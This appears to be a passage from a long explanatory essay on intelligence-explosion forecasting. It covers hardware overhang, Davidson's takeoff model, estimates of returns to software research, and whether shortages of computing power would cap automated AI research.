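|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10 years | 32 |
| 20 years | 1,024 |
| 30 years | 32,768 |

A project limited by hardware would also reach 1,000 copies, but 20 years after its first one, which gives everybody else time to notice.

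Sandberg thinks it is hard to defend the common view that AI will be very difficult and will therefore arrive late and change things slowly. If difficult software causes a long wait, hardware should accumulate in the meantime, and a large stock of hardware makes for a sharp explosion. A sudden explosion would leave little time to make the AI safe and would reward whoever gets there first. Sandberg considers deliberately slowing Moore's law but doubts that anyone would want to. Another option is to speed up the development of brain emulations (software copies of scanned brains), in the hope that hardware would be their limiting factor.

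A late explosion could still be gradual. The hardware could be late, if chips stopped improving or the brain turned out to do much more computing than Moravec estimated. Vinge mentions a minority view that single neurons are so capable that the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short. The first human-level program could also be so inefficient that it needs all the hardware available. In chess, for example, a desktop computer would have been enough for Stockfish, but the first program to beat a world champion in a match used 256 special chips. So the program people actually have may leave almost no hardware overhang, even if the best possible program would leave a huge one.

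Shulman and Sandberg's explanation for the delay also weakens their forecast of what follows it. If ten times as many human researchers can't do the work in a tenth of the time, a thousand artificial ones won't do it in a thousandth. With λ at 0.5, they would speed research up about 32-fold, which is still a sharp acceleration. But the steps that had to happen in order before the breakthrough would mostly still have to afterwards, so running each AI faster would help more than running extra copies. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) rely on this in *The Intelligence Explosion* when they argue that if software arrives last, the hardware may already be able to run AIs at far more than human speed. But for many years chip makers have added computing power mainly by adding processors, which is more useful for running extra copies than for making each one think faster.

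### Training one AI pays for running millions

In Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, the machine that produces the first human-level AI has little capacity to run a second. Modern AI is different because developers have to train a model before they can run it, and training takes far more computing power than running one copy. Solomonoff had already pointed out in 1985 that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train and the next one cheap, since the first machine's memory could be transferred to it. Moravec had also imagined factory computers, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would learn once on behalf of all the robots. *Explosive growth from AI automation* adds that developers can spread the cost of training a model over a vast number of running copies, which isn't possible with the cost of a person's education.

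The gap comes from the amount of data. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if the best balance between computing power and data in AI also held for brains, a brain would need to learn from about 10,000 times as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime. At 80 years per lifetime, that is 800,000 years of experience. To get through it in four months, a developer would need enough hardware to run at least 2.4 million brains at once, and that hardware would still be there after training ended.

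Davidson's own worked example, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gives a larger number:

- Training takes 10^32 operations over four months, so the hardware performs about 10^25 operations a second.
- Afterwards, the developer uses a tenth of it, or 10^24 operations a second, for AI research.
- Each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, so 100 million copies can run.

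If hardware doubles every two years, a project that began with room for one copy would need 53 years to make room for that many. So an early explosion need not be gradual. Even if hardware is the limit and the AI arrives as soon as anyone can afford to train it, the overhang may be far larger than a 20-year delay would create.

Davidson then estimates how fast the copies would improve their own software. About 20,000 good researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling took 40,000 years of work. If the next doubling takes 100 times as much work by the time human-level AI exists, 100 million copies could do those 4 million years of work in about two weeks, and Davidson allows a month. This assumes that research divides perfectly among any number of workers. The original 20,000 people would need 200 years for the same doubling, and if λ is 0.5, replacing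 them with 5,000 times as many copies cuts this only to 2.8 years.

The number of copies is uncertain too. If training took a hundredth as much computing and each copy needed the same amount to run, the 100 million copies in the example would become 1 million. Developers can also make a weaker model perform better by giving it more computing power for each task, such as by having it write out its reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best. The first AI able to replace a human researcher may therefore need a lot of computing to run. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much as in the example, there would be 100,000 copies.

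### Hardware and software improved together

Whether hardware or software was holding AI back in 2022 depends on the measure. By Davidson's figures, the largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Spread over three months, that takes hardware equal to nearly 4,000 brains on Moravec's estimate, so by this measure there was already a large hardware overhang and software was the bottleneck. But Davidson's median guess was that training a human-level AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations, about 300 billion times as many as that run, which would mean the hardware was far from sufficient. Better algorithms reduce the hardware that training requires, so the same shortfall can be described as a lack of either.

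*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of training compute at 4.5-fold a year. Effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, was growing tenfold a year. At 4.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes less than five years, instead of the 20 it would take if compute doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending, since the computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling only about every two and a half years. A hardware-limited explosion could also go faster than Moore's law, as long as the AI's owners could buy or rent more chips.

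Each generation of models was useful enough to sell, and customers and researchers used computing power as it became available, rather than leaving it idle until someone found a single missing idea. Neither of Shulman and Sandberg's two cases has occurred in its pure form. A forecaster needs a model in which hardware and software grow together and AI gradually takes over the work of improving them.

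### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson built one at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and thanked Shulman for many of the core ideas. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, assumes that AI becomes more capable as the effective compute used to train it rises:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × software efficiency

Davidson's best guess is that training an AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20 per cent of them, weighted by what people earn from each task. An AI counts as able to do a task if a firm could profitably hand the task over to it after less than a year of engineering. Davidson's main measure of the speed of takeoff is the time AI takes to go from 20 per cent of tasks to all of them.

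The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simple illustration in which spending grows at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year, and operations per dollar and software efficiency each grow at 40 per cent. The rates add up to 110 per cent, so a 10,000-fold increase takes a little over eight years. The full model's median is about three years, because its growth rates rise as investors "wake up" to the value of AI and spend more, and as AI takes over a growing share of research on software and chips. The model uses equations like Jones's for both kinds of research. A CES function with ρ at −0.5 limits how far extra AI labour can make up for the tasks that AI can't yet do.

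The model's dates already look too late. In its median scenario, as Alexander describes it, an AI investment boom begins around 2034 and AI can do all cognitive tasks in 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045, with a takeoff of 3.6 years. In 2023 Alexander already thought 2034 was far too late, and the boom came about a decade earlier than the model predicted. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran the model with newer evidence, which moved the date for full automation of the economy from around 2040 to 2030. Alexander also suspected that forecasters adjust such models until the date matches what people around them already believe. This model's sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones leave plenty of room for that.

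The forecast of a short takeoff is harder to check because it is hard to tell when AI passes the 20 per cent mark. The definition counts work that firms could hand over, whether or not they have done so. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a more recent and even shorter estimate from the AI Futures Project, which expects a year and a half, at full speed, between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable because their starting points differ, but neither leaves much time between partial and complete automation.

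Davidson finds that a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival if the difficulty of building human-level AI is held fixed, because weaker systems have done less to speed up research beforehand. In the model, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three. This agrees with Shulman and Sandberg, though for a different reason. But if human-level AI is easier to build than expected, it arrives earlier and takeoff is also faster, because the gap between partial and full automation can't be as large. Lowering the training requirement from 10^36 operations to 10^31 shortens takeoff considerably.

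A late and fairly gradual takeoff is also possible. AI might automate the easiest fifth of cognitive work long before the rest, and Davidson gives about a 40 per cent chance that getting from that fifth to all of it takes more than five years. A takeoff of more than ten years requires human-level AI to be very hard to build. Shulman and Sandberg found a late, gradual takeoff difficult to defend because they pictured hardware waiting for one breakthrough. In Davidson's model, partly capable systems use that hardware before human-level AI arrives. If nobody has trained a human-level AI by about 2035, there may be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing systems, and developers could use it to automate AI research sooner. The longer the delay, the more weaker AI can help with the research, which tends to end the delay.

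The 2010 forecast is therefore only partly right. Spare computing power at the time of a breakthrough does make a sudden explosion more likely. But the date of the breakthrough is a poor guide to how much computing power will be spare, because training leaves a large stock of hardware whenever the breakthrough comes, and earlier systems may already be using it.

### Software-limited and software-only

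Shulman and Sandberg's "software-limited" singularity is easy to confuse with the "software-only" singularity of later writers. "Software-limited" describes the period before human-level AI, when software is the last missing ingredient. A software-only singularity, or software explosion, concerns what happens once AI can do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems becoming dramatically more capable by finding better algorithms, training methods and data for existing hardware.

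Whether hardware or software is the last obstacle to building an artificial researcher does not determine whether a software explosion follows. A company might wait years for enough chips to train its first artificial researcher, which then sets off a software explosion on the same chips. Or the software might come last, so that the company could run thousands of copies immediately, but each further improvement might take more work than those copies can supply.

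In Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case, more AI labour needs more hardware. But if the first AIs halve the computing power that each copy needs, twice as many copies can run on the same machines, and all of them can work on the next halving. Whether each halving comes sooner than the last depends on the returns to software research.

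## When would AI research done by AI speed itself up?

Each gain in software efficiency lets more AI researchers run on the same hardware, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the research gets harder.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so two copies of the researcher can then run on the same hardware. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other.

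| Doubling | Copies at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of the workforce, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows toward a halt. If the number rises by half each time, the doublings get shorter, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The dividing line is when the number doubles each time, because it then grows exactly as fast as the workforce.

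### Deriving the threshold

Jones's equation for research makes the same point in general form:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for running artificial researchers. The number of copies at work, L, is then proportional to C × A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this becomes the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. In the toy model, λ is 1, and r is 0.63 when the number of papers needed triples and 1.7 when it rises by half.

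Some papers instead use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values differ, so estimates of r from different papers are directly comparable only if they define it the same way.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent more time.

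| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| Thirty doublings (about a billion-fold) | 13 months | 8 years |
| Infinite efficiency | about 15 months | never |

Progress below the threshold can still be fast. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first ten months. With r at 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

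The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and the model reaches infinity after 29 months instead of 15.

### Chess programs and other software

Nobody can measure r directly until AI does all the research. But r is also roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles, so we can estimate it from the record of human research. The quickest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which gives exactly λ/β if both rates have been constant.

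Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that this shortcut can give a badly wrong answer. Their best data came from Stockfish, the open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They converted each version's gain in Elo points into the increase in computing power that would have had the same effect, at about 99 points per doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted Jones's equation to all 255 data points, allowing for random shocks and for a sudden jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, they got a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

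This estimate is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could be above it. The research group Epoch AI, where all three worked, gives chess the most weight because chess has the best data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats the result as weak evidence against a runaway process. The result calls for caution partly because the input was the number of tests, not the number of people. The estimate therefore describes the returns to more testing, and adding AI systems to do research would not necessarily allow more tests to be run.

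For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
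| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a planning method) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but we can't tell from a single average whether Jones's equation fits the field. The highest estimate is based on especially little evidence. Erdil and colleagues combined the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a result from a paper on SAT solvers, which reported that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

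The figures also measure different kinds of efficiency. Deriving the threshold requires the efficiency of *running* an AI, since that determines how many copies can work at once. The computer vision figure measures training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs.

Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed the figures that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole American economy, and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two series rise together so closely that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The β of 3 for the American economy is therefore a weaker benchmark than it looks, because it depends on assuming that researchers drove the growth.

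### From computer vision to AI research

Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision estimate of 1.4 the most relevant to advanced AI. They also roughly estimate r for algorithms in general. In the median class of algorithms, efficiency on large problems rose by 28 per cent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent. That would make r about 4, but this estimate relies on the same shortcut that gave an answer three times too high for chess.

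Eth and Davidson then adjust for progress that these figures miss. Developers improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. Software research also produces new abilities, not just ways to achieve old ones with less compute. They think each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, and settle on a range for r of about 1 to 4.

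In all of these records, however, researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments, but in a software explosion the hardware stays the same. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2. That range runs from half the threshold to twice it, so it doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

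Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns these adjustments into a single number:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
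| Researchers can no longer look for ideas that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easier ideas run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Most of these steps change r by more than the gap between the final estimate and the threshold. For example, the doubling for capability is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 lowers the final estimate to about 1.0. Davidson and Houlden give a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and think it about 60 per cent likely that progress would at least begin by accelerating.

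### How fast, and for how long?

Davidson and Houlden need two more numbers to forecast an explosion's speed and size. The first is how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which would supply 900 times as much labour. Progress would speed up by much less than 900-fold, because researchers duplicate one another's work and need computers for experiments. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that overall AI progress would become between two and 20 times faster. In a simple version of the growth model, software progress becomes about 15 times faster. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling would take about 11 days.

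The other number is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first such AI takes 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. That suggests software could improve 10,000-fold just by matching human learning, though they allow for anything from 100-fold to a million-fold. Human learning is probably not the limit. A brain sees little data for its size, much of that data is irrelevant to any one job, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. For these reasons they add four to ten orders of magnitude, for a total of 6 to 16, and admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

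In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. By then the pace is at most about a third faster than it was just after the initial jump, and it slows from that point on. So in an explosion with typical parameters, most of the speed-up comes from the large initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. A "year of progress" includes the gains that used to come from more computing power. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, it would take six years' worth of software gains to produce three years of overall progress.

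Comparing these results with a simpler forecast, in which the pace jumps by the same uncertain amount and then stays constant, makes the effect of r clearer.

| Progress | In the model | If the pace never changed after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| More than 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| More than 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| More than 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

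Over a full year, the runs in which progress speeds up roughly cancel out those in which it slows down or reaches a limit. The 60 per cent forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the guess about the initial jump. Acceleration has a much larger effect on the chance of a short, extreme burst.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which developers have to retrain each new model from scratch. Training can take months, so they assumed that whenever software progress became twice as fast, developers would use one doubling of efficiency to halve the length of a training run. Retraining barely changed the results. In another version, AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. They call the analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

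### Do the data measure research?

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates of r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 3.2. The 90 per cent ranges for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, extend below 1.

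Ho and Whitfill themselves argue that such numbers can't settle the question. The number of papers on language is a poor measure of the work behind language models, because the models also draw on ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to research on computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves that research out, but including all vision papers would add a lot of irrelevant work.

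They also tried measuring research effort at OpenAI alone. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models rose about threefold. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, r comes to just under 1. But this measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimate.

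The output data are no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume it was constant. Progress may have sped up when developers learned to train models that reason at length before answering.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses one of these problems by estimating the efficiency of running AI instead of training it. Its preferred evidence is the fall in the computing power that open models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. Combined with three older estimates for training, this evidence suggests that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing that growth rate by the growth rate of OpenAI's staff gives an r of about 1.1 for efficiency alone, or 1.4 using only the preferred evidence. Both figures are ratios of growth rates, so the warning from chess applies to them too.

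Other errors could push r in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that some improvements, including the transformer, help much more at large scale, so some gains attributed to researchers may have been possible only because hardware grew. But even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, so more capable AI could be worth more than the estimates assume. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even unlimited copies of GPT-2, an early language model that could barely hold a conversation, would have little effect on the world.

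### A workforce of millions

Chan and colleagues published their report in September 2026. They include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, with Eth and Davidson among them. They estimate how large an automated workforce could be:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day.
2. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day.
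3. Dividing one by the other gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes, perhaps optimistically, that AI as good as a top expert would cost no more to run than current models.

Chan and colleagues expect this workforce to grow 100-fold "over months or years" if efficiency gains continue at their current pace. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Their evidence is that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a 100-fold rise would take between eight months and two years. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, so the rise would take longer with software improvements alone.

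They then estimate how quickly progress would accelerate by averaging Ho and Whitfill's results over the three fields. This gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Training efficiency has recently doubled every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. In the same model, progress becomes infinitely fast only two months later, so the forecast depends on the model staying accurate almost until the point where it breaks down.

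The 17-month estimate also depends heavily on λ, which the data barely constrain. Erdil and colleagues' 90 per cent range for λ in computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the obstacles to an explosion. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months.

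Ho and Whitfill have a more basic objection to using Jones's equation here. Economists developed it for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. On Chan and colleagues' own numbers, going from thousands of researchers to millions multiplies the workforce by about 1,000. With λ at 1.40, software progress would become nearly 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take about 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues avoid this absurd result by starting from today's pace, which leaves out the jump in the workforce. They also acknowledge that the equation may fail for very large amounts of labour.

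### The missing experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They suggest three kinds:

- Give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how much progress each team makes.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still help in large ones.
- Separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms.

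There is some evidence on the second of these. Josephson, reporting work by a University of Chicago team, found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and check. But nobody seems to have run the randomised trial. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed it as ideal new data. They noted that it would be expensive and suggested replacing human teams with AI labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

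Such a survey would be easy to run but would collect opinions about a situation that no manager has seen. Better evidence may have to come from the AI companies, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. That division could determine whether AI research speeds itself up. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research, holding it fixed cuts each of their estimates of r to a third of its value, which puts all of them below 1.

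## Would a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

In a software explosion, a company has to make all its progress on the chips it already owns. Better software lets more AI researchers run on those chips, but they also need chips to test their ideas. If a million of them share equipment that a few thousand people used before, most may spend their time waiting for a turn.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), based on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, concludes that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Companies already spend heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Epoch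 AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from larger companies' discoveries.

One reply is that very capable AIs would waste fewer experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives the sceptic's answer that this gain comes only once. After researchers have made every experiment as informative as it can be, ideas keep getting harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments than the last, and a fixed stock of chips can't supply them.

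### A ceiling on speed

The CES function quantifies this objection. In a simple case, AI labour and computing power are the two inputs to software progress, they have equal weights, and computing power stays at its present level. If ρ is below zero, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the computing power term, which has a weight of one half. The pace of progress therefore cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers there are. If ρ is −1, the ceiling is twice today's pace, as with the bakers and their ovens. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling, and at zero the pace rises with the square root of the amount of labour.

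| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill, and ρ stays at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6.

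Any ceiling on research effort eventually ends the acceleration. Once effort reaches that ceiling, more efficient software no longer speeds up the research, and each doubling takes longer than the last if β is above zero. Progress could still be very fast for a while. Suppose software efficiency doubles every three months today, and practically unlimited AI labour raises the pace 32-fold. The first doubling then takes about three days. If β is 0.5, each later doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, and efficiency still rises a thousandfold in about seven months. A shortage of computing power can therefore prevent an explosion, in the sense of ever-faster growth, while still allowing several years' progress in a single year.

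Even without a ceiling, progress might not accelerate. At ρ = 0, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight. Ho and Whitfill found that fixed computing power cuts r by two-thirds in this case.

A forecaster therefore needs an estimate of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI, whose argument Davidson was answering, used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Davidson reports that other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

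### What the AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figures with figures from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the computing power used for research.

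Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the same mix and spend a smaller share of its budget on chips. Whitfill and Wu found that when computing power became 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee. This elasticity of about 2.6 means that the two are close substitutes, and it corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so there is no ceiling.

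They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. They measured the supply of such experiments by dividing a company's research computing by the computing power it used for training. Training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

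If the first version is right, a software explosion needs only an r above 1, as in the simple model. If the second is right, it needs a β below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They don't claim to know which version is correct. The first version has better data but fails a simple check. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left the estimate unchanged, but it fell from 2.6 to about zero.

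The second version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, the ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true fraction was constant. But a constant fraction also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and that number is the input whose importance they want to measure. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

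Past growth in computing power is evidence against one form of the bottleneck argument. The CES ceiling applies to both inputs, so a fixed number of researchers should also limit what extra chips can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in training has grown far faster than companies' staff. If researchers and raw computing power were strong complements, extra chips would by now be almost useless, and companies would hardly be competing to buy them. The bottleneck argument is more plausible if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because then most of the new chips went into making each experiment bigger. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in this way, and that nobody knows whether they must.

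### Better experiments, or smaller ones

Davidson thinks ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. One reason is that economists have usually estimated ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers may have no use for them until it reorganises production, and economies seem to take decades to make such changes. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

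These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show that the true figure for AI is higher. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, so it could understate or overstate how much a shortage of computing power slows progress. The long-run estimates are also close to zero, and at values near zero fixed computing power still reduces r a great deal.

Davidson also argues that economic estimates measure the effect of more workers but not of cleverer ones, who would choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

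Recent tests of AI agents give this some support. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had OpenAI's Codex agent repeat eight research projects on much more powerful chips. Its papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agent's weakness was in designing experiments. At present, better judgement might help such an agent more than better hardware would, though that could change once its judgement improves.

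*TasteVal* (2026) measures how far an AI's choice of experiments stretches a given amount of computing power. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 did better the more it reasoned. In the most expensive setting, computing power went 1.38 times as far as in the next one down, although the 95 per cent interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. The extra reasoning raised the total cost by 53 per cent, and spending that money on experiments would have bought more computing power than the reasoning saved.

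This trade-off matters in a software explosion because AI systems that do research run on the same chips as their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. They found no public data on the size of that share at any company.

Davidson's most important reply is that the supply of experiments can grow even if computing power doesn't. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, and so run twice as many experiments at that level. Both inputs then grow together. A sceptic can answer that the largest models also become more capable, so researchers need to experiment at a higher level, and the number of near-frontier experiments they can run stays the same.

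Davidson gives two reasons why a shortage of computing power might not stop the acceleration. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from tests that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's computing power. Second, algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run.

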